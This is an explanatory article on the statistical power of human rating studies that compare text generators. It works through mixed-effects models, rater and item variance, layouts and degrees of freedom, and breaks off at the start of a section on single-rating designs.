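# Statistical power of human rating studies: modelling variation among raters and items

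## What a human rating study measures and what statistical power means

In a human rating study, people score the outputs of two or more systems so that a researcher can compare the systems' average quality. Such studies are common in machine translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks where automatic measures are a poor guide to quality. The statistical power of a study is the probability that it finds a significant difference when a difference of a stated size exists. Power grows with the number of raters (the people who score) and the number of items (the inputs that the systems respond to). It also depends on how much raters disagree about which system is better and how much the answer varies between items. A power calculation that treats all raters as identical therefore overestimates power.

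In the simplest case, two text generators, A and B, each produce an output for every item, which may be a prompt, a document or a sentence. Raters score each output, often from 1 to 5, and analysts may convert the scores to run from 0 to 1. One rater's scores for the two outputs on the same item form a rating pair, and subtracting one score from the other gives that rater's difference on that item. The researcher averages the differences and tests whether the average is distinguishable from zero.

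*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that the most common design at a large language-processing conference in 2019 was three raters and 100 items. Some studies are much larger. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 raters judged ten models' answers to 62 questions, scoring each answer on a five-point scale for how close it was to an expert's reference answer, which produced 29,140 ratings.

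### Standard error, significance and power

A different group of raters or set of items would have produced a somewhat different average. The standard error is the typical size of this variation, defined as the standard deviation of the average across many repeats of the whole study. For independent numbers, it is their standard deviation divided by the square root of how many there are. This formula fails when the numbers are not independent, as with a hundred differences from one person.

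A significance test compares the observed average with its standard error. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the systems were equally good. By convention, a result is significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result when there is no difference. The false-positive rate is 5% if the standard error is correct, but higher if the standard error is too small, and readers can't detect this problem from the printed result.

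Power concerns the opposite mistake, missing a difference that exists. Card and colleagues illustrate it with a population in which 65% of people prefer dialogue system B. A study that asks 100 people has over 80% power to show that B is ahead, while a study that asks 25 has about 30%. In the smaller study, at least 18 of the 25 people (72%) must prefer B for the result to be significant, so any significant result in B's favour exaggerates the true figure of 65%. A significant result is therefore not evidence that a study had high power. Computing power afterwards from the observed difference does not help either, because that calculation only restates the p-value.

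Researchers usually want at least 80% power. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study would detect with that probability. In a study with many raters and many items, it is about 2.8 standard errors.

### Three raters who disagree

Suppose three raters each score both systems on 100 items, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average differences, B minus A, are +0.20, +0.05 and −0.10. The mean is 0.05 in B's favour. The standard deviation of the three numbers is 0.15, so the standard error across raters is 0.15/√3, or about 0.09. The mean is just over half a standard error from zero (p = 0.62), so these data are not good evidence that people in general prefer B.

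The same ratings can look much more decisive if we average the three raters' differences on each item, which gives 100 numbers with the same mean of 0.05. If their standard deviation is 0.20, a plausible value, the standard error across items is 0.02, so the mean is 2.5 standard errors from zero and p is about 0.01. The arithmetic is correct in both calculations, but the first describes how the result would vary with new raters, and the second how it would vary with new items rated by the same three people.

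Adding items would not resolve the disagreement among the raters. With 10,000 items, the standard error across items would drop to 0.002, and each rater's average would measure that rater's own preference very precisely. But the third rater would still prefer A, and the spread among the three raters would stay roughly the same.

The minimum detectable difference is about 0.06 when calculated across items and about 0.49, half the length of the scale, when calculated across raters. The second figure is larger partly because its standard error is larger. The calculation across raters also has only three values, too few to estimate their spread well, and this raises the multiplier applied to the standard error from 2.8 to about 5.7.

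*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports three people's ratings of eight systems, which form 28 pairs. A paired test over items found a significant difference in 19 of the pairs, and in 13 after correction for multiple tests. A test over raters found no significant differences. A test of all eight systems at once gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ when it compared the system differences with the residual noise, and 0.76 when it compared them with the raters' disagreement about systems.

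The count of zero does not show that the eight systems are equally good, because a test on three raters would miss all but enormous differences. The directions of the differences are more informative. All three raters favoured the same system in only 5 of the 28 pairs, fewer than the 7 expected if each had ranked the systems at random.

### The mixed-effects model

Testing over only raters or only items ignores the chance variation that comes from sampling the other. A mixed-effects model is a regression that accounts for both sources of variation at once. It includes fixed effects, which have a single value for the whole population (here, the average difference between systems), and random effects, which vary among the sampled raters and items. Singmann and Kellen (2019), in *An Introduction to Mixed Models for Experimental Psychology*, suggest thinking of the random factors as the part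 of the design that a researcher wants to generalise over. The analyst mainly wants to know how widely random effects vary, rather than their value for any one person.

The model for a single rating is:

**rating = baseline + rater intercept + item intercept + (system difference + rater slope + item slope) × system + residual**

In symbols, for rater *r* and item *i*:

$$y_{ri} = \beta_0 + R_{0r} + I_{0i} + (\beta_1 + R_{1r} + I_{1i})\,x + e_{ri}$$

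Here *x* stands for the system, with the value −½ for A and +½ for B. The baseline β₀ is then the average score over both systems, and β₁ is the difference B minus A. Coding the systems 0 and 1 instead changes the meaning of the intercept variation, which then describes scores for only the system coded 0 (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*).

If the baseline is 0.60 and system B scores 0.05 higher than system A, a harsh rater with a random intercept of −0.15 gives A 0.425 on average and B 0.475. Both scores are low, but the difference is still 0.05 because subtracting one rating from the other in each pair removes the rater's harshness.

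A rater who prefers A's style, like the third rater in the example above, has a negative random slope. With an ordinary intercept and a slope of −0.15, this rater gives A 0.65 and B 0.55, a difference of −0.10. Subtracting A's score from B's does not remove the slope, which is present in each of the rater's hundred differences. Rater slopes therefore limit what a study can detect, while rater intercepts cancel out when each rater scores both systems equally often.

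Items also have intercepts and slopes. A prompt on which both systems do well has a positive intercept, and a prompt that suits B better than A has a positive slope. In the data of Aledhari and colleagues, Claude's answers deviated from the reference by 47.0% of the scale on average and Gemini's by 49.4%, a gap of 2.4 points. Yet Gemini was 13.8 points closer to the reference on reasoning questions, and Claude was 36.8 points closer on professional knowledge questions. The reported spreads and correlation imply that the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of roughly 30 points across questions. With 62 questions, the 2.4-point gap therefore has a standard error of nearly 4 points, however many people rate the answers.

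The residual is what remains in a single rating after all of this. It includes lapses of attention, rounding to the nearest scale point, and a rater's particular liking for B's answer to item 12. That liking may be stable, but the analyst can separate it from momentary noise only if the rater scores the same output more than once.

Card and colleagues use this model for rating studies. It has seven quantities to estimate: the baseline, the system difference, the variation in the two intercepts and the two slopes, and the residual variation. It treats ratings as points on an evenly spaced scale with normally distributed noise, which they call an imperfect assumption. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, object that the step from "very disfluent" to "disfluent" need not be the same size as the step from "slightly disfluent" to "slightly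 fluent", and they recommend a model that uses only the order of the categories.

### The model in lme4 notation

Many researchers fit such models with lme4, a package for the statistical language R. With "rater" in place of Howcroft and Rieser's "participant", their formula is:

`rating ~ system + (system | rater) + (system | item)`

In the model formula `rating ~ system + (system | rater) + (system | item)`, the rating depends on the system, and the intercept and the system effect each vary by rater and by item. The vertical bar means "varies by", and `(system | rater)` is short for `(1 + system | rater)`, where the 1 stands for the intercept. The model also includes a baseline and a residual, which the formula doesn't show. Each row of the data file holds one score and its rater, item and system.

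By default, lme4 also estimates a correlation between intercepts and slopes, one for raters and one for items, in case harsh raters, for example, tend to favour one system. A double bar, as in `(system || rater)`, leaves the correlation out. Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2015), in *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models Using lme4*, warn that the fit then depends on where the predictor's zero lies, which is another reason to code the systems −½ and +½.

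The shorter term `(1 | rater)` gives each rater an intercept but no slope. "We used a mixed-effects model" can mean either version. *ScholarEval* (2025), which compares an evaluator of research ideas with a deep research system, uses a mixed model because some experts "may be consistently higher or lower raters". The random part described in the paper has one column per rater, which amounts to an intercept for each. This model accounts for raters who are harsh overall, but not for raters who prefer A's style.

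The full formula also cannot make up for having only three raters. Singmann and Kellen say that estimating how much raters or items vary takes at least five or six of them in practice, and they recommend at least 20 for adequate power.

### Crossed and nested layouts

In a crossed layout, several raters score the same items. The study by Aledhari and colleagues is fully crossed, since all 47 raters scored every answer. In a nested layout, each rater scores items that no one else scores. A crossed layout lets the analyst tell a harsh rater from a hard item by comparing different raters' scores for the same item.

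Many real datasets fall in between. The current lme4 manual, *Package {lme4}* (Bates, Maechler and colleagues, 2026), describes a dataset of 73,421 lecture ratings by 2,972 students at ETH Zurich, each of whom rated only some of the 1,128 lecturers. Howcroft and Rieser consider it rare for every rater to rate every item. In their simulations, each rater sees 25 items and never sees the same item from both systems, so there are no rating pairs.

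Three numbers describe the size of a layout: *m*, the total number of raters; *n*, the number of distinct items; and *K*, the number of raters who score each item. Papers often report only *K*, which is easy to mistake for *m*. The following layouts all require 300 rating pairs.

| Layout | Raters (*m*) | Items (*n*) | Raters per item (*K*) | Items per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scores everything | 3 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
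| Four batches of items, each with its own three raters | 12 | 100 | 3 | 25 |
| Each rater has their own items | 12 | 300 | 1 | 25 |

The first two have the same items and the same *K*, and a paper could describe both as "100 items with three ratings each". But the first samples three people's preferences and the second samples twelve. If raters' average differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the example, the standard error across raters is about 0.09 with three people and about 0.04 with twelve. (In practice it would be slightly higher than that, since each average now rests on 25 items.)

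The distinction also affects how researchers reuse old ratings to plan new studies. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compares schemes that track raters across items or within batches with one that draws raters separately for each item and keeps no record of how the same person scored other items. Without a record of who gave which score, a rater's consistent preference for A looks like noise that varies from item to item, and such noise averages out as items are added.

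## How rater and item variation set the smallest detectable difference

The mixed-effects model gives a short formula for the standard error when *m* raters all score both systems on the same *n* items. The derivation uses variances (squared standard deviations) because the variance of a sum or difference of independent quantities is the sum of their variances.

### From one rating pair to the standard error

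The model codes system A as −½ and system B as +½, and each score has its own residual. Subtracting a rater's score for A's output from the same rater's score for B's output on one item therefore leaves:

$$d_{ri} = \beta_1 + R_{1r} + I_{1i} + (e_{riB} - e_{riA})$$

The baseline and the rater and item intercepts are the same in both scores, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The residuals remain because a lapse of attention while scoring A is unrelated to a lapse while scoring B. The difference therefore has twice the noise variance of a single rating.

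The study's estimate is the average of all *mn* differences. One rater's slope occurs in *n* of them, so averaging over items leaves it whole, and only averaging over raters makes it smaller. One item's slope occurs in *m* of them, and only averaging over items makes it smaller. The residuals are different in every pair. The variance of the estimated difference is therefore:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{mn}$$

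Here σ_R, σ_I and σ_e are the standard deviations of the rater slopes, the item slopes and the residuals. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

Judd and colleagues give an equivalent formula in their catalogue of designs, but they code the two systems as −1 and +1. Their slope is therefore half the difference between systems, so anyone who takes slope standard deviations from a model coded that way has to double them before using the formula above.

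### A worked example

Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, derives the minimum detectable difference by adding two distances. In a large study, an estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Eighty percent of estimates fall no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true difference. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero.

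The multiple of 2.8 is for a two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction. A one-sided test can detect a difference only in the direction the researcher hopes for, and its multiple is about 2.5. Bloom argues that studies meant to inform a decision should use one-sided tests, but acknowledges that most evaluators do not. The results below use 2.8, and using 2.5 would change them only modestly.

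Card and colleagues estimated typical standard deviations from several large rating datasets. In their "high variance" setting, on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviations are 0.11 for the rater slope, 0.14 for the item slope and 0.26 for the residual. The example treats the slopes as variation in the full difference, B minus A, which fits their simulation results. If B is better by 0.10 on average, a rater slope standard deviation of 0.11 means that about 18% of people would still prefer A when their ratings are averaged over many items.

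With three raters and 100 items, the terms are:

- **Raters:** 0.11² / 3 = 0.00403
- **Items:** 0.14² / 100 = 0.00020
- **Residual:** 2 × 0.26² / 300 = 0.00045

The variance terms add up to 0.00468, which gives a standard error of 0.068. The minimum detectable difference is 0.19 of the scale's range, or about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

Treating all raters as identical means that no rater favours either system more than the others do, so the rater term is zero. The variance is then 0.00065, the standard error 0.025, and the minimum detectable difference 0.07. A researcher who plans the study this way will expect it to detect differences less than half the size of the smallest it can actually detect.

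Assuming identical raters causes an equally large error in power. If B is truly better by 0.10, the difference is 3.93 standard errors from zero under that assumption, past the cutoff of 1.96, and the calculated power is about 98%. With the rater term included, the difference is only 1.46 standard errors from zero and power is about 31%, so the study will probably fail to detect the difference. Card and colleagues warn that a simulation with identical raters "might overestimate power", as it does for this design.

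Some of these studies will still produce a significant result. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that the minimum detectable difference refers to the true difference, while the cutoff for significance applies to the estimate and is about 70% as large. Here the cutoff is 0.134, so an estimate of 0.14 would be significant even though the minimum detectable difference is 0.19. Every significant result in B's favour would therefore exaggerate the true difference of 0.10 by at least a third.

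In this example, a single rating pair has a variance of 0.167. Differences in raters' preferences (the rater slopes) contribute only 7% of it, and most of the rest is residual noise. But rater slopes contribute 86% of the variance of the study's average, because the formula divides their variance by 3 and the residual variance by 300.

Evaluators of social programmes see the same effect in experiments that assign whole schools or towns to a treatment, because people in the same town resemble each other, much as the differences from one rater do. In *The Core Analytics of Randomized Experiments for Social Research*, Bloom (2006) calculates that if 10% of the variation lies between groups and each group has 100 members, the standard error is 3.3 times as large as it would be under individual assignment. In the rating example, including the rater term multiplies the standard error by 2.7.

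The result depends on how much raters disagree. If the rater slope were 0.05 instead of 0.11, the minimum detectable difference would be 0.11 and the power to detect a difference of 0.10 would be about 74%. If the slope were 0.02, the minimum detectable difference would be 0.08, and treating raters as identical would do little harm. A researcher can't tell from the number of ratings alone which case applies.

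### Why more items cannot make up for few raters

Adding items does not change the rater term, because that term does not contain *n*. Increasing the number of items from 100 to 1,000 lowers the minimum detectable difference from 0.19 to 0.18, and it would still be 0.18 with unlimited items. The same increase raises the power to detect a difference of 0.10 from 31% to 35%, and more items would not raise it further.

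Three people can also be unrepresentative by chance. If the average person prefers B by 0.10 and preferences vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.11, about 6% of all possible groups of three prefer A on average. A researcher who happens to recruit such a group will get the wrong answer, and adding items will only measure that group's preference for A more precisely.

The limit falls as the number of raters grows. With unlimited items, the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 × 0.11/√*m*, so a study needs at least ten raters to have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.10. The other way to lower the limit is to use raters or items that are more alike, but Judd and colleagues point out that the results then apply only to people or items of that narrower kind.

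This limit is an instance of a general result that the same three psychologists published in 2014. When all raters respond to the same items and the number of items is fixed, adding raters raises power only toward a maximum, which may be far below 100%. The same is true of adding items when the number of raters is fixed. Judd and colleagues call the result surprising, since many researchers assume that enough participants will make any study adequate.

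Their example has few items and many people, the reverse of the rating example. Each item appears in only one of two conditions, and the conditions differ by half a standard deviation. If there are eight items and item variation makes up 30% of the total variance, power can't exceed about 19%, however many people take part. With 32 items, the maximum is about 70%. If item variation makes up only 10% of the total, the maximum is about 47% with eight items and 99% with 32.

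*Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) reports simulations of experiments in which people produce words or phrases online. With 20 items, power stayed below 60% even with 96 participants. The effect of the experimental conditions varied more across items than across participants, and adding items often raised power more than adding participants.

Whether a study needs more raters or more items therefore depends on both the variances and the numbers of raters and items. In the rating example, the item slope (0.14) is slightly larger than the rater slope (0.11), but there are 100 items and only three raters. With the same 100 items and unlimited raters, the minimum detectable difference would fall to 0.04.

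A simpler calculation shows how quickly the benefit of extra items shrinks. *Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) studies experiments in which each person repeats a task *k* times. The variance of people's averages is the true variance between people plus 1/*k* of the variance within a person. In data from 504 people on a gambling task, raising the number of trials from 5 to 40 cut the number of people needed for the same power from 400 to 200. Going from 40 trials to 100 gained very little.

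The same calculation applies to one rater who scores a set of items that no other rater scores. The variance of that rater's average difference is 0.0121, from the rater's slope, plus 0.1548 divided by the number of items. The two parts are equal at about 13 items. With more items than that, most of the spread between raters' averages reflects real differences in preference, which further rating does not reduce.

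### Four ways to collect 300 rating pairs

A researcher could collect 300 rating pairs from three raters who each score 100 items, or from more raters who each score fewer. When raters do not all score every item, the formula divides the residual variance by the number of rating pairs instead of by *m* times *n*. The rater term still depends on the total number of raters, and the item term on the number of distinct items, provided that the work is evenly spread.

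| Layout | Rater term | Item term | Residual term | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters, all on the same 100 items | 0.00403 | 0.00020 | 0.00045 | 0.19 |
| 30 raters with 10 items each, three raters per item (100 items) | 0.00040 | 0.00020 | 0.00045 | 0.09 |
| 30 raters with 10 unshared items each (300 items) | 0.00040 | 0.00007 | 0.00045 | 0.085 |
| 300 raters with one unshared item each (300 items) | 0.00004 | 0.00007 | 0.00045 | 0.066 |

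Most of the improvement comes from increasing the total number of raters from three to 30, which halves the minimum detectable difference even if the items and the number of raters per item stay the same.

Group experiments show the same pattern. In Bloom's calculations, an experiment with 30 groups of ten people (300 in total) can detect an effect of 0.46 standard deviations, while one with ten groups of 480 people (4,800 in total) can detect only effects of 0.65 or larger.

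Giving each of the 30 raters their own items lowers the minimum detectable difference only slightly further, because the item term is already small with 100 items. The gain is much larger compared with having all 30 raters score the same ten items. That design would also have 300 rating pairs, but its minimum detectable difference would be 0.15 instead of 0.085.

Judd and colleagues show that this holds in general: with the same number of responses per person, giving everyone different items is always more powerful than giving everyone the same ones. But finding enough items is difficult. In their example, 30 people who each respond to 15 items would need 450 items if nobody shared. As a compromise, they suggest splitting the people into three groups of ten and giving each group its own 15 items, for 45 in all. Sharing also has a benefit that the table does not show, because without any overlap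 the analyst can't separate the variation in item slopes from residual noise, and a researcher planning a later study needs to know both.

With 300 raters, the residual makes up 81% of the variance. Residual noise alone would give a minimum detectable difference of 0.059 for 300 rating pairs, so no arrangement of raters and items can do better than that without collecting more ratings. The figure for 300 raters, 0.066, is also close to the 0.07 that the identical-raters calculation gave for three people. Ignoring rater slopes amounts to treating 300 rating pairs from three people as if they came from 300 people. (Recruiting and training 300 people costs more than paying three for longer, so the most powerful layout is not always the best one to buy.)

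The table also assumes that raters do equal amounts of work. If one rater does much more than the others, that rater's preference has more influence on a simple average of all the differences. Suppose one of 30 raters does half of the work and the other 29 share the rest equally. The rater term is then about as large as it would be with four raters doing equal work. With 100 items and 300 rating pairs, the minimum detectable difference is 0.17, compared with 0.09 if all 30 raters did equal work. A mixed-effects model can recover some of the loss by giving the busiest rater less weight.

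### Raters who see only one system

All of these layouts use rating pairs, so the rater intercepts cancel. Some studies instead assign each rater to one system. A harsh rater then lowers only that system's average, so part of the difference between A and B comes from differences between the two groups of raters.

If half of the *m* raters score A and the other half score B, each system's average rests on *m*/2 people. The intercepts add a variance of 2σ²/*m* to each average, where σ is now the standard deviation of the rater intercepts. Subtracting one average from the other adds the two variances, so the variance of the difference grows by:

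$$\frac{4\sigma_{R0}^2}{m}$$

The slopes contribute as before. In the layout with 30 raters, 100 items and a minimum detectable difference of 0.09, each rater scores ten items for both systems, which makes 20 ratings per rater. If each rater instead scores 20 items for only one system, the numbers of raters, items and ratings stay the same, and the intercept term is the only change to the formula.

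This matters more when raters differ more in harshness. The "high variance" setting has a rater intercept of only 0.01, which leaves the minimum detectable difference at 0.09. But when Card and colleagues fitted their models to individual datasets, rater intercepts ranged from 0 to 0.11. At 0.11, the minimum detectable difference rises to 0.14. Matching the precision of the paired study would then take about two and a half times as many raters and ratings, even with a matching increase in items.

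Item intercepts behave the same way. They cancel when both systems respond to the same items, but they add to the variance when the systems respond to different items, because one system may get the easier set.

In an intermediate design, every rater scores both systems but never on the same item. Rater intercepts still cancel, because each rater's harshness lowers both systems' averages equally. A rater's liking for particular items, such as questions about history, raises the scores of both systems' answers to those items, but it does not cancel here because the rater scores only one answer per item rather than the pair.

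Such personal tastes can be large. Judd and colleagues cite a study in which 31 people judged the attractiveness of 60 faces. Individual tastes for particular faces accounted for 33% of the variance, differences between faces on which people agreed for 26%, and differences in the raters' overall generosity for 15%. Judgements of text may be less personal, but the model used here counts these tastes as residual noise, so its residual term may be too large for studies with rating pairs. This has little effect with three raters, where the residual is a tenth of the variance, but with 300 raters the true minimum detectable difference could be noticeably lower than 0.066.

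Considering only power, Judd and colleagues recommend that people respond in both conditions whenever there is a choice. But they warn that the order of presentation may affect the scores, the response to one output may carry over to the next, and people who see both conditions may guess the study's purpose.

### Degrees of freedom

The figures so far assume that the standard error is known, but the analyst has to estimate it from the same ratings. With three raters, there are only three numbers for estimating how widely raters differ. Their deviations from their average must add up to zero, so any two determine the third, and the estimate therefore has two degrees of freedom.

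An estimate with two degrees of freedom is very unreliable. In about 22% of samples of three, the sample standard deviation is less than half the true value. The three raters then seem, by chance, to agree closely, so the estimated standard error is too small and an unremarkable average difference looks significant.

The usual remedy is to take the cutoff from the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the standard error. With two degrees of freedom, the cutoff is 4.30 instead of 1.96. An analyst who keeps 1.96 will find a significant difference in about 19% of studies of equally good systems, instead of the intended 5%.

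The following table shows how these numbers change with the number of raters when disagreement among raters is the only source of error.

| Raters | Degrees of freedom | Correct cutoff | False-positive rate at 1.96 | Multiple of the standard error for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4.30 | 19% | 5.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.78 | 12% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.26 | 8% | 3.2 |
| 30 | 29 | 2.05 | 6% | 2.9 |

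Bloom treats 2.8 as a good approximation above about 20 degrees of freedom. The penalty for a small sample is severe with three raters but mostly gone with ten.

In a real study, items and residuals also contribute to the standard error, and the analyst can estimate their variances much more precisely. Judd and colleagues combine the sources with Satterthwaite's approximation, which gives a single number of degrees of freedom, close to that of whichever source contributes most of the variance. For three raters and 100 items, it is about 2.2, because rater slopes contribute 86% of the variance.

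The earlier figures for three raters were therefore too optimistic. With 2.2 degrees of freedom, the cutoff for the t-value is about 4.0, and a difference must be about 5.3 standard errors to be detected with 80% power. The minimum detectable difference is about 0.36, not 0.19, and the power to detect a difference of 0.10 is about 15%, not 31%. The simulations of Card and colleagues also overstate power, because they count a result as significant when its t-value exceeds 1.96, whatever the number of raters. Even with unlimited items, the minimum detectable difference stays at about 0.36, because the standard error falls only slightly and the degrees of freedom also fall, to two.

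For the layouts with 30 raters, the multiple is about 2.9, so the minimum detectable difference is still about 0.09. This is a quarter of the corrected figure for three raters with the same number of ratings. With unlimited items, detecting a difference of 0.10 now requires at least twelve raters instead of ten.

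## When raters and items should count as random samples

The variance formula has a term for raters and a term for items because it treats both factors as random, meaning as samples from larger populations. A factor is fixed if the researcher wants to know only about the particular raters or items in the study. Treating a factor as fixed rather than random can change whether the same ratings give a significant result.

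Psychologists first debated this choice in experiments on words. Coleman raised the problem in 1964, and *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (Clark, 1973) made it widely known. Suppose an experiment finds that people recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. The usual test compares the average difference with its variation across people, so a small p-value is evidence that other people would also recognise these nouns faster than these verbs. But the 20 nouns may happen to be easy, and other nouns might show no advantage. The fallacy is to analyse the words as fixed and then draw a conclusion about the whole language.

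Researchers make the same mistake with ratings when they test across only raters or only items and then generalise to both.

### Clark's test and what became of it

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, call the test across people F1 and the test across items F2. With two conditions, each F is the square of a t-value, which is the difference between the condition means divided by its standard error.

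Clark proposed a single statistic, F′, that allows for both kinds of variation. It requires a response from every person to every item. Locker, Hoffman and Bovaird (2007), in *On the Use of Multilevel Modeling as an Alternative to Items Analysis*, explain that experiments on response times almost never meet this requirement, because researchers discard the times for wrong answers. The smallest value that F′ could take is much easier to compute:

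$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 \times F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

With two conditions, this equals the squared difference divided by the sum of the two squared standard errors. In the earlier example of three raters who disagree, F1 is 0.33 and F2 is 6.25, so min F′ is 0.32 and p is about 0.6. The result that looked convincing across items is not significant once the test also allows for variation among raters.

Min F′ is conservative, meaning it misses some differences that F′ would detect. Each of the two standard errors includes residual noise, so their sum counts that noise twice. For three raters and 100 items in the "high variance" setting of Card and colleagues, this double counting makes the standard error only 5% too large. If neither raters nor items differed in which system they favoured, it would be 41% too large.

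Psycholinguists adopted min F′, but most later replaced it with the simpler rule that F1 and F2 must both be significant. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, checked a leading journal from 1993 to 1997. Of 124 relevant articles, 120 reported only F1 and F2, and the other four also reported min F′.

The simpler rule is wrong because each test still leaves out one source of variation. If a difference is 2.1 standard errors from zero in each of two large-sample tests, both are significant, but the difference is only 1.5 standard errors from zero when the two errors are combined. (Relying on just one of the tests is riskier still: in the simulations of Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, the false-positive rate could reach ten times the intended rate.)

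In a real example from Locker and colleagues, 38 students decided whether strings of letters were words. The 39 real words differed in how common their similar-sounding neighbours were. The effect was significant across students (F1 = 16.1) and across words (F2 = 5.3), but min F′ was 4.0, with a p-value of 0.053. Locker and colleagues recommend a mixed-effects model instead, which can also handle missing responses. Their model gave an F of 5.4 and a p-value of 0.027. It had random intercepts for students but no random slopes, so, like F2, it did not account for how much the effect varied from student to student, which probably explains why its result is so close to F2.

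### Are items random samples at all?

Wike and Church (1976) questioned whether experimental materials are random samples. Researchers choose words deliberately, often so that two sets match in length or frequency, rather than drawing them at random from the whole language. Similarly, people who write test prompts choose ones that seem useful or interesting.

A model should keep its item term even when the prompts are not a random sample. Dropping the term means assuming that a second set of prompts, chosen in the same way, would show exactly the same difference between systems. Keeping it does not correct for bias in how the prompts were chosen, which no standard error can measure. If a developer writes prompts that happen to suit the new system, a thousand more prompts by the same developer will repeat the bias, while the standard error gets smaller. Raters are not a random sample either,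 since they are usually whoever signed up, but researchers generally accept that raters vary.

Raaijmakers and colleagues agreed with Clark that requiring both F1 and F2 to be significant has no statistical basis, but they argued that F1 alone is often the correct test. If a researcher pairs each noun with a verb of similar length and frequency, the two sets can no longer differ much by chance. Counterbalancing goes further, because half of the participants see each item in one condition and half see it in the other, so neither condition gets the easier items.

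In rating studies, both systems usually respond to the same items, so the item intercepts cancel. The item slopes do not, so F1 is correct only if they are negligible or if the researcher wants to know about these items alone. *A Further Look at "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"* (2003) considers a version of this problem in which only some of the items in a counterbalanced experiment show the effect.

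Suppose that system B is better by 0.5 on one prompt in ten, perhaps those that involve arithmetic, and that the systems are equal on the rest. The average difference is then 0.05, and the item slopes have a standard deviation of 0.15, close to the 0.14 in the "high variance" setting. About 12% of random sets of 20 prompts would contain no arithmetic, and a study using one of them would find no difference however many people rated the answers. Another 13% would contain at least four arithmetic prompts and make B's advantage look at least twice as large as it is.

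The advice to use F1 would do a lot of harm in a study with many raters and few items. It would do little harm with three raters and 100 items, where leaving out the item term makes the standard error only 2% too small.

### When the test set is itself the target

The strongest reason to treat items as fixed is that the researcher is interested only in those items. Suppose a hospital wants to rewrite its ten discharge leaflets. Two systems each write all ten, and 30 patients score every version. The hospital will print the better set, so it does not need to know how the systems would do on other leaflets.

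The item term, σ²_I/*n*, then drops out of the variance formula, while the rater and residual terms stay. With the "high variance" figures, the minimum detectable difference falls from 0.15 to 0.08. If B's leaflets score significantly higher, the hospital can conclude that patients like its own would prefer this set of leaflets on average, but not that B writes better leaflets in general.

The example works partly because the hospital will print the same texts that the patients scored. Many systems, however, give a different answer each time they receive the same prompt. If a study collects only one answer per prompt, an unusually good or bad answer becomes part of that prompt's item slope, and dropping the item term treats the answer as fixed along with the prompt. A company that will send the same 100 prompts to a system every day needs several answers to each prompt to estimate how well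 the system usually handles them.

The 62 questions in the study by Aledhari and colleagues are harder to defend as the full set of interest. Treating them as fixed removes the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so the small gap between Claude and Gemini may become statistically significant. But the finding would apply only to one set of answers to those questions, and most readers want to know which model to use for their own questions.

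There are also cases in between. If the population of items is small, the study may include much of it, and the item term shrinks in proportion to what is left out. For a population of *N* items, the term becomes:

$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{n} \times \frac{N-n}{N}$$

If the hospital tested ten leaflets chosen at random from 40, three quarters of the item term would remain, compared with only a sixth if it chose them from 12. The term is zero when *n* equals *N*, because the items are then fixed, and the correction makes almost no difference when *N* is very large.

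### When a panel's judgement is the standard

Raters can be a fixed factor for the same reason. Suppose a company employs three lawyers who check every contract summary before a client sees it. It asks all three to score how well its current model, A, and a new model, B, summarize the same 100 contracts. The company will adopt B if these lawyers prefer its summaries.

The rater term, σ²_R/*m*, drops out of the formula, but the item and residual terms stay because the lawyers will see other contracts in future. With the "high variance" figures, the minimum detectable difference is then 0.07, compared with about 0.36 when the three raters are treated as a sample from a larger population. No other design choice in this example gains as much precision without new ratings, so researchers may be tempted to call any three raters a panel.

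If the lawyers' average differences are +0.20, +0.05 and −0.10, as in the earlier example, the test across items, which is the right one here, gives a p of about 0.01. The company can conclude that this panel would, on average, give B's summaries of similar contracts higher scores. It cannot conclude that lawyers in general prefer B, because that requires the test across raters, where p is 0.62. Even that test could not show that clients prefer B, since three lawyers are not a sample of clients.

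One way to check whether a panel really is fixed is to ask what would happen if a member left. If the first lawyer resigned and the replacement had the third lawyer's preferences, the panel's average would change from +0.05 to −0.05, in favour of A. A company that would still regard the new panel's judgement as equally valid has been treating its lawyers as interchangeable representatives of a profession, and its analysis needs the rater term. (If it has four such lawyers and asks three, the same correction as for leaflets applies, and a quarter of the rater term remains.)

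The average across lawyers also has to be the quantity of interest. With the "high variance" figures, one lawyer's average difference over 100 contracts has a standard error of about 0.04, so the first lawyer's preference for B and the third's preference for A are both significant. If every lawyer has to approve each summary, adopting B could cause more delay even though its average score is higher. Reporting the three lawyers' results separately would show this disagreement and require no extra data.

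*Two Emojis of Difference* has the same problem. Its significant results across items are valid for the average of three particular people, but often at least one of them did not share the average preference.

### When each rater gives one rating

In some studies, each person makes a single judgement. Suppose 300 visitors to a website each type their own prompt, see answers from A and B, and score both once. Each rater contributes only one difference, so the 300 differences are independent.

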